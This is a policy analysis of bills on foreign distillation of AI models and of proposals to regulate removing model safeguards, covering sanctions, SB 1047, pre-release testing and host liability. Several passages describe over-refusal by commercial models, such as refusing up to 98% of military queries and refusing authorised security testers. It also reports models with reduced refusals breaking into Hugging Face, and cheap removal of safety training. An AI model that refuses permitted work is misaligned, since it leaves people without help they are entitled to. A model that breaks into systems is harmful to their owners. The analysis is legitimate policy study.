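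Identity checks would still help in court, because a laboratory that passed a check with someone else's passport would have acted much more like the defendant in *Cuomo* than a laboratory that only invented a name.

### The defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so sponsors often try to attach other measures to it. In June, Huizenga offered the text of H.R. 8283 as a separate division of the House version (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). FDD Action and its allies lobbied to include it. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December.

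The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), released the same day, has nine divisions, none named after Huizenga's bill. The provisions of Huizenga's bill could still be under another heading, such as "Other Matters". Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) indicates that the House and Senate still had differences to settle.

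Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow version of the antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether it survived the negotiations.

| Bill | Main measure | Is it compulsory? | Latest clear stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 | Public list of attackers, Entity List vote, blocking sanctions | The list and the vote are; sanctions are optional | Committee approval in April; offered as a defence amendment in June |
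| BLADE Act | Entity listing and blocking sanctions | Yes, unless the president grants a waiver | Introduced in the Senate |
| Schiff-Banks bill | Antitrust exemption for sharing and coordination | No | Introduced in July |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | NIST guidance on distillation attacks | NIST must write it; companies need not follow it | Unveiled in October |

### Whether sanctions would change incentives

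Supporters of sanctions argue that extraction is currently worth the expense. When a developer closes an account, the laboratory using it loses a few dollars and buys another. Harrigan told Johnson that China may prefer to stay six to 12 months behind, spend 5 to 10% as much, and overtake American companies when those companies' funding falters. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) calls for penalties that make attacks "cost more than they yield". Only a government can impose penalties that large, since a developer can do little more than close accounts and sue.

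How much sanctions or an Entity List designation would hurt depends on the firm. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and customers around the world, so blocking sanctions could damage it badly. A start-up with Chinese investors and no American property has less to lose. Entity listing may also add little for a firm that is already listed, such as Z.AI, which was added in January 2025. The US agencies still accused it of distillation in September 2026, though some of the alleged conduct may predate the listing. IAPS notes reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, which suggests that export controls don't always keep those chips out of the country.

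Sokhansanj doubts that sanctions would stop distillation and thinks they may work better as punishment or as a tool of foreign policy. Sanctions might still be worthwhile even if they only persuaded two of the six accused firms to stop, or delayed each new model by a few months. That depends on how much extraction contributes to the firms' progress, which is disputed.

Americans would bear some of the burden. Cloud companies would have to screen their customers, and according to the Just Security article, blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for American firms with products built on Chinese open-weight models. The article argues for using the powers anyway, with licences and transition periods to limit disruption.

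### Fraudulent access or rights in the answers

Sokhansanj would leave distillation alone and target the fraud around it: false accounts, disguised connections and attempts to return after a ban. His best argument is that a few companies would control much of the field if they could stop everyone else from learning from their models' outputs. Those companies trained their models on other people's writing, and they use open-source software and learn from their users' conversations.

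Sokhansanj is particularly wary of calling distillation trade secret theft. IAPS wants H.R. 8283 to declare that identified attackers have engaged in activity connected to significant trade secret theft, which would help the government use a 2022 law that authorizes sanctions for such theft. IAPS intends the change for foreign attackers only, but he fears that the idea would spread to private lawsuits and other legislation. An American developer could then cite Congress's view when suing an American start-up.

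One objection is that a rule against fraud misses laboratories that don't need to lie. A foreign company could open an account in its own name through a subsidiary in a permitted country, or buy a million answers from someone who had collected them honestly. If extraction threatens national security, it does so regardless of how the copier got access. But Congress could deal with those cases through sanctions or export controls, without giving developers any rights in the text their models produce. H.R. 8283 mostly takes this approach, though its clause on terms of service comes close to having the government enforce developers' bans on training on their models' output.

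### How much to narrow the bill

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supports H.R. 8283 but wants changes. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, argues that federal sanctions should not depend on private contracts, which differ between companies, change often and forbid many harmless activities. She would limit sanctions to cases that involve both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities. This would protect the student with 500 answers and the Toronto company that misread its contract.

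A supporter of the broader wording could answer that officials would have no reason to pursue a student, and the Budget Office's forecast of very few cases supports this. This argument is weaker for the list, which officials must publish. The bill also gives companies no special procedure for challenging their place on it. Maldonado therefore wants a public summary of the evidence for each name, with intelligence sources kept secret. If a case rested almost entirely on secret sources, the government could still use the Entity List, which does not require it to publish its evidence.

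A drawback of Maldonado's narrower definition is that it would exclude a foreign laboratory that openly broke a developer's terms on a huge scale. A better compromise might treat a breach of terms as enough only above some large volume of queries, or only after the developer had told the customer in writing to stop. The second condition would resemble the rule in *Power Ventures* and give an honest customer a chance to comply.

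Maldonado also asks for explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing, and for the government to explain its own practices. In a 2026 strategy, the Defense Department asked for models without usage policies that limit lawful military work. Maldonado cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of relevant military queries, and sees pressure to remove those refusals through training. She considers such training very different from extraction because the government has a licence, but she wants Congress to make the difference explicit.

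### Open models and second-hand copies

The argument that restrictions are futile is strongest once a copier has published its model's weights, because other laboratories can then train on that model without contacting the original developer. The Just Security article acknowledges research describing this among Chinese laboratories, and accepts that sanctions on named companies cannot easily reach it. A laboratory that loses access to Claude could also switch to a strong open-weight model, perhaps with little loss.

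Whitesides answers that every month of delay gives the United States time to build safeguards. Second-hand copies are another reason to act early, since nobody can make one of a new closed model until someone has extracted from it. But the value of a delay depends on how people use it, and none of the four bills appears to require American developers to use the time to improve their safeguards.

Restrictions could also hurt developers of open models who have done nothing deceptive. Sokhansanj points out that distillation helps people without vast computing power or stores of user data to build useful models. H.R. 8283 would not punish an American university, but it could apply to a Canadian or French one that trained an open model in breach of a developer's terms. The bill protects anyone who gets the developer's permission, though a university would have to ask a company whose products its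 free model might replace.

### The bills and the four cases

The laboratory in case 1 fits every part of H.R. 8283's definition if the closed model has an American owner. The government could name it, restrict its supplies and freeze its American property, but its published weights would stay online. IEEPA does not let the president block imports of "information or informational materials", and federal trial courts relied on that exception in 2020 to halt restrictions on TikTok. Nobody appears to have tested whether the exception protects people who download model weights.

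The hobbyist in case 2 has not extracted anything from a closed model, so H.R. 8283 and BLADE would not apply, even if the hobbyist lived in Beijing and had removed every refusal.

H.R. 8283 refers to "querying", which does not describe copying a file of weights, as the thief does in case 3. BLADE refers to "extraction", so it might cover a foreign thief who broke through access controls to build another model. Neither bill clearly covers the people who later put up the mirrors, because they took nothing from the developer's systems.

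The customer in case 4 broke the developer's terms, which is enough under both bills if the customer is foreign. A Canadian company could be put on the public list for conduct that would, at worst, expose its American competitor to a contract claim.

Both bills treat a copy with excellent safeguards the same as a copy with none. No provision of H.R. 8283 as introduced depends on whether a copy has safeguards, although supporters often cite missing safeguards as a reason to act. The bill would not cover a foreign laboratory that paid for permission to train on a model's answers and then published a copy that refuses no requests. If a laboratory had no permission, the president could make good safeguards a condition of lifting sanctions, but the bill does not require this.

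## Proposals to regulate the removal of safeguards

The extraction bills would not affect the hobbyist in case 2, who took nothing from a closed model. A law about safeguards could, but its drafters would have to decide whether the duty falls on the person who removes the safeguards, the original developer, anyone who modifies the model, the site that hosts the result, or only someone who uses it to do harm. A ban on removal, the most direct option, has attracted the least interest.

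### A ban on removing safeguards

No legislature appears to have considered a general ban on removing safeguards, and scholars who write about modified models mostly propose testing and registration requirements. Drafters could start from section 1201, the American ban on breaking digital locks, and drop its link to copyright. The new law might make it an offence to knowingly remove safeguards against serious harm from a capable model, to publish the modified model, or to supply a tool made for removing such safeguards.

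Such a ban makes sense only if refusals prevent some harm and most people cannot remove them without help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly supports the second point, saying that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards but that highly motivated attackers are a concern. Removal is cheap for anyone who knows how. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. A determined attacker would do this despite a ban, so a ban would mainly affect people who rely on altered models that others upload. The offence of publishing would therefore matter more than the offence of removal, which police would rarely discover if someone altered a model at home and kept it there.

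The most serious objection is that a ban on removing safeguards would legally enforce whatever restrictions developers chose. A developer may train a model to refuse a request because the answer could help a terrorist, but also because it could embarrass the company or anger a government. Drafters could address this by limiting the ban to safeguards on listed subjects, such as biological weapons.

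### Hospitals, censorship and models that never refused

A hospital might run an open-weight model in its emergency department that refuses to give the lethal dose of a common painkiller for a child, which a doctor treating an overdose needs to know. Retraining the model to answer would remove a safeguard, so a broad ban would make it an offence. A ban limited to biological weapons would not, though the hospital's infectious disease specialists might encounter refusals on that subject too.

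Safeguards can also hinder the people who protect a hospital's computers. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that commercial models regularly refuse to help authorised security testers, even those with a contract and written permission. When models that OpenAI was testing with reduced refusals broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the defenders were using commercial models that restricted the skills they needed.

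Some refusals are political. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about subjects like the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 to answer them and published the result as R1 1776. An American ban on removing any safeguard would have prohibited this and so enforced Chinese censorship. A ban that covered only safeguards on listed subjects would avoid this problem, but some refusals are hard to classify. For example, someone who retrains a model to write false news about a candidate may also claim to be removing political censorship.

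A ban on removal would also miss models that never refused anything. Developers often publish a "base" version of a model, which has finished pre-training but has not learned to refuse. Someone who trains a base model to follow instructions but not to refuse has not removed a safeguard. The same is true of the laboratory in case 1 and the customer in case 4 if they never taught their models to refuse. A developer could spare its users any risk of prosecution under the ban by publishing models without refusals.

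Legislators could avoid that incentive by regulating the result, as the EU did with nudification apps. They could make it an offence to publish a model that gives substantial help with, say, a biological weapon and lacks adequate safeguards, whether the safeguards were removed or never existed.

| Example | Ban on removing any safeguard | Ban on publishing a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons |
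|---|---|---|
| Researcher who removes refusals and keeps the model private | Offence unless exempt | Not covered |
| Hospital that retrains a model to discuss overdoses | Offence unless exempt | Not covered |
| Company that publishes a model without its political refusals | Offence | Covered only if the model also gives such help |
| Developer of a capable model that never had safeguards | Not covered | Covered |

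### Exemptions for good-faith research

Researchers remove a model's refusals so they can learn how refusals work and how to make them harder to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had to attack their own models to find out whether filtering the training data protected those models. A ban on publishing altered models would still allow private experiments, but researchers also share these models so that others can check their results.

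Section 1201 has a narrow exemption for encryption research, which applies only if the researcher first makes a good-faith effort to get authorisation. A similar condition for AI would let a developer delay a study that might embarrass it. Section 1201 also permits security testing with the authorisation of the computer's owner, which someone studying a downloaded model on their own machine would already have.

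The limits on use in California's SB 1047 did not apply to a developer who used a model only for training, "reasonable evaluation" or legal compliance. Because an exemption for evaluation depends on what people do with a model, it could protect an unpaid amateur as well as a professor. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing.

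Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in the US Senate in July 2026. It would have the National Security Agency (NSA) run a secure facility where outside experts could test models before release. The NSA could limit what they published to protect classified or proprietary information. The facility would help with the most dangerous experiments, but it wouldn't protect someone who studies a published model elsewhere.

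A workable exemption might let anyone alter a model for research, and require them to store it securely and restrict sharing only if it has dangerous abilities. Malicious uploaders would call themselves researchers, but officials could check how they stored and shared the model without having to judge their motives.

### Free-speech objections

In the United States, a ban on stripped models would face a First Amendment challenge. The closest precedent is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which arose after a hacker magazine posted the DVD-decryption program DeCSS online. A federal appeals court held that computer code can be speech, but it upheld an order under section 1201 to take the program down because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A government defending the ban would argue the same about model weights, which convey even less to a human reader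 than code does.

Challengers would answer that a language model produces text. A ban on removing refusals about one subject restricts answers because of their subject, and courts usually strike down such laws unless the government proves a compelling need and has no less restrictive way to meet it. A narrow ban on help with weapons of mass destruction might survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid training and expert advice for terrorist groups, even when the training covered peaceful uses of international law. A ban on removing any refusal at all would be much harder to defend.

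Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In *Garcia*, the chatbot case, Judge Conway said she was not yet prepared to hold that they do. Even if the model has no right to speak, its users may have a right to receive information. European human rights law allows proportionate limits on expression for public safety, so a narrow ban would probably be easier to defend in Europe.

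### SB 1047 and testing before release

Most proposals make the original developer responsible, because the developer is easy to identify and can still decide not to publish the model. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, remains the most detailed attempt to hold developers responsible for altered copies. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, at a computing cost of more than $100 million.

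The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before training a model. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for risks from "post-training modification", which the bill defined to include removing safeguards against hazardous misuse. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a "covered model derivative", would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but not harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

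A derivative could be an exact copy, a copy altered without fine-tuning, or a copy combined with other software. Read literally, the oddly drafted clause on fine-tuned copies covered only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so removing a model's refusals for $200 would not by itself have made the copy a derivative. That may not have mattered much, because the duty to test for modifications applied regardless of their cost.

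The bill also required developers to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies they controlled, since nobody can recall published weights. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a later violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the first penalty could be as much as $10 million.

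The law firm Fenwick noted that SB 1047 focused on developers' liability rather than on how people later applied their models, which could discourage developers from publishing weights. Governor Newsom's veto instead raised concerns about which models the bill covered, according to Foley & Lardner (2024). He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as expensive ones. The hobbyist's 70-billion-parameter model would have been far below the bill's threshold.

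According to *MAIAM*, a July 2024 report by the federal telecommunications agency NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. NTIA recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act later if necessary.

### Whether such a test would ban open models

A test could measure what a model can do without its safeguards, on the assumption that people will remove them. Because retraining can undo refusals, a model with dangerous knowledge would fail this test however carefully its developer had taught it to refuse. Opponents can fairly say that requiring models to pass would in effect ban open weights above some level of ability.

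Supporters reply that a developer can pass the test by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model, which seems more promising for biology than for hacking. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers who choose open release should accept the work of building safeguards suited to it. Supporters also say the test can measure the danger a release *adds*, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss. Regulators would then block a release only if it let people do something seriously harmful that they could not already do. They would still need to limit the total danger that a series of small increases could add.

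Developers can also release only part of an AI system. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2025) describes openness as a question about the system's separate components. For example, a developer might publish its training code and evaluation results but keep the weights of its most capable version closed.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, disputes the claim that testing open models is pointless because users can remove their safeguards. He argues that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by distilling or fine-tuning them, and that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the operator of a closed model can stop a customer's fine-tuning, while nobody can stop it on a downloaded copy.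 A better reply is to test open models with their safeguards removed as well.

### The dispute of July 2026

The release of Kimi K3 prompted some US officials to consider banning Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, technology companies published a letter opposing restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which had 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). It asks Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). The letter compares open weights with the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. It argues that open weights increase competition and give customers control over their own data, and that closed models are not inherently safe because attackers can breach or misuse them.

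OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic did not sign. Three days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He added that the tests would have to be global and include China to work.

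Amodei rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence such as a vaccination campaign takes years. He wanted testing to settle the question before release, and did not say that open models always help attackers more.

Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its business. They included David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The technology writer Mike Masnick made the accusation in a headline, writing of open-weight models that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, calls distillation a form of learning, not theft, and warns that restricting open models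 would leave developers worldwide building on non-American ones.

Masnick's point about distillation does not undermine the case for testing, because tests would apply to a model however its developer trained it. The accusation of self-interest is more relevant, because a large company can pay for tests more easily than a small team can. Mishcon de Reya thinks the right solution is to exempt less capable models, but does not want AI laboratories to set the threshold alone.

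### The Senate draft and its rivals

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block the release of unsafe models. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the draft would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company whose model was blocked could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, including the use of AI to design biological weapons. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

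*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had published no text by mid-September. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* reported that members were already looking to the new Congress that convenes in January.

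A power to block releases suits open-weight models because it applies before anyone has a copy. But a bill limited to "the most advanced" models might not cover them. By the time Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 at hacking, several newer closed models could have been ahead of both. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would still cover a model after newer ones had overtaken it.

Warner's bill does have such a threshold. It covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at seriously dangerous tasks, so a developer could not avoid the bill's requirements by showing that the model refuses those tasks. The developer would have to give the NSA access to the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The NSA's resulting guidance would be voluntary.

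The enforcement clauses in Warner's bill fit closed models better than open-weight ones. A developer that skipped the 21-day period could be fined at least $100,000 a day, but would first have seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. A developer cannot withdraw a model once other people have downloaded its weights. The daily fine applies while a model "controlled by that person" is available, and the publisher of an open-weight model could argue that it no longer controls the copies.

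Anthropic circulated a bill of its own, which leaked in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, partly because Anthropic's version made models harder to block and set no standards for the evaluators who would test them. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

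The word "imminent" would be a particular problem for open weights, because the danger may arise months after release, when someone removes the model's safeguards and someone else uses the altered version. If the government has to wait until harm is close, copies will already be in circulation.

### Liability for foreseeable removal

Legislators could instead let developers decide what to publish and make them pay if a copy stripped of its safeguards causes harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* mentions a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. American states now differ on whether a developer can avoid liability because someone else removed the safeguards. A clear rule that foreseeable removal is no defence would settle the question.

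Liability doesn't require officials to predict which models are dangerous, and it gives developers a reason to test models that fall below any regulatory threshold. But a claimant would still have to show that the stripped model made a difference to the harm, and a small developer could not pay for a catastrophe. Compulsory insurance would help cover the damages, though insurers would have little claims history for setting premiums. Developers might also keep harmless models closed, because defending even a weak lawsuit is expensive.

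### Duties for people who modify models

The scholarly proposal closest to a rule on removing safeguards is in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). The proposed law would cover only modifications of models that are already regulated. Anyone who knowingly altered such a model's safeguards in a significant way, or made another change that they had reason to believe created an unacceptable risk, would have to register with a regulator and explain what they had changed and why. They would also have to show either that the risk was acceptable or that they had reduced it, for example with new safeguards.

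Ten minutes of retraining could be enough to trigger duties under this rule, unlike under the EU's one-third threshold. Williams and colleagues point out that thresholds based on cost miss cheap changes such as removing safeguards. The hospital could comply by keeping its model on a restricted internal system. It might have no duties at all, because the proposal allows an exemption if the original developer has shown that the model is safe without its safeguards. The hobbyist who removes a dangerous model's safeguards and uploads it would have to add something in place of the refusals, which would defeat the purpose of the upload.

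Other EU laws have triggers similar to the one in the Product Liability Directive. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the Machinery Regulation's trigger is also an unforeseen change that creates or increases a risk. The Cyber Resilience Act's trigger is a change that affects compliance with security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. None of these definitions depends on how much work the change took.

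A regulator could also measure the change in behaviour directly. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives the example of a medical model that recommended urgent care in 29.0% of test cases before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. The EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold for when such a shift counts as a substantial modification. Any threshold would need to specify a minimum test size. If a model refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests before retraining and 90 of a new 100 afterwards, the difference could easily be due to chance, whereas a fall from 950 to 900 out of 1,000 almost certainly is not.

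People would look for ways round the trigger. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company might steer a model with prompts instead of retraining it, and then argue that it had made no substantial modification. A trigger based on behaviour makes this harder, because the model's answers change whether the company prompts or retrains it. Settling whether an altered model counts as a new one would also help. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that the Commission's guidelines leave this uncertain because they do not clearly define a model.

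Enforcement is the greater weakness. Modifiers range from large companies to individuals all over the world. Many could not afford proper tests or may not know that their fine-tuning weakened a safeguard, and malicious modifiers would not register. Williams and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They recommend voluntary guidance first, then duties for original developers, and direct duties for modifiers only if the evidence of harm justifies them. In March 2025 they found verified examples of harm "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to trace harm to a modification.

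Proponents compare their approach with aviation, where anyone who wants to make a major change to a certified aircraft must show that the whole aircraft is still safe. Regulators exempt minor changes from most of this process. But an aircraft has a registered owner and has to land somewhere, whereas a hobbyist can upload an altered model anonymously. Registration would therefore work better if hosting sites refused to publish altered versions of regulated models without a registration number.

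### Hosts and cloud companies

MacCarthy would ban open models that fail a safety assessment and enforce the ban through companies that American law can reach. These include sites such as Hugging Face, where people usually download models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose servers people often rent to run them. He answers the objection that copies spread around the world in minutes by comparing the ban to gun laws, which governments enforce even though some criminals still get guns. A ban would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would be less likely to look for them.

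Enforcing a ban through cloud companies would work better for large models than for small ones. Most people who want to run a model as large as Kimi K3 need a data centre, but the hobbyist's model, compressed, can run on a powerful home computer that no cloud company sees. Cloud companies would also have to know what their customers were running. SB 1047 would have made them check a customer's identity, but only if the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, and removing refusals takes far less. Inspecting every customer's files would catch more banned models but greatly reduce customers' privacy.

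Hosts could screen uploads themselves. Garcia and colleagues counted only a few hundred new models a month with their safeguards removed, excluding copies, which is few enough to test. Finding them would be harder, because uploaders would stop mentioning the removal in model names. A host could limit the work by testing only altered versions of models that a regulator had listed as dangerous, using a standard set of dangerous requests.

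Removing models only when notified would cost hosts less, but only if the notices came from someone able to judge the models. If anyone could demand a model's removal by claiming it was unsafe, developers could target their competitors' models. A regulator could instead issue the notices, publish its reasons and let uploaders appeal.

A host could also leave a risky model online but check who wants it and why. *MAIAM* and Mishcon de Reya both favour tiered access, with more freedom for users who accept more accountability. This would let a researcher or security tester get a model that refuses fewer requests. These checks are less reliable when users can download the model, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed. The host could instead run the model on its own servers and let approved users access it there, but the hospital could not then use it for records that must stay on the hospital's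 machines.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) opposes restricting open weights, partly because fine-tuning can also remove a closed model's safeguards. It would instead hold companies liable for deploying modified models, and platforms liable for hosting deployments without attestation, a technical proof of what is running. This would give businesses a reason to check what they use, but would have little effect on people who run models without safeguards at home.

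### Punishing only harmful use

A government could punish only people who do harm, without regulating the removal of safeguards or the modification and hosting of models. Hacking, fraud and making biological weapons are already crimes. American law also makes it a crime to distribute instructions for a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them in a violent federal crime. The argument for this approach is that most people who want a model that refuses less will never hurt anyone, and that copies of models without safeguards will circulate even if the law forbids it.

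The objection to relying on punishment is that it comes too late for the worst harms. A prison sentence does not deter someone willing to die in an attack, and it cannot stop an epidemic that has already begun. Amodei's worry about biology fits this objection best, because one attacker could do enormous damage before anyone had a vaccine.

Supporters can reply that an attacker needs more than instructions. Under the EU's rules on explosives precursors, sellers of certain chemicals must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. Williams and colleagues offer these rules as a model for vetting AI customers, but the rules are also an example of a government controlling dangerous materials while leaving the chemistry in textbooks. Companies that make DNA to order can likewise check the sequences that customers request. These controls would work whether an attacker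 had learned from a book or from a model stripped of its safeguards.

Hacking needs no special materials, so the defence is to repair software before attackers find the flaws. Mishcon de Reya compares this with cryptography, where engineers assume that an attacker already knows the algorithm and design the system to be secure anyway. Replacing old systems is expensive and takes years, and organisations such as hospitals would have to pay for it, not the people who publish models without safeguards. A government that chose this approach would have to help pay for the repairs.
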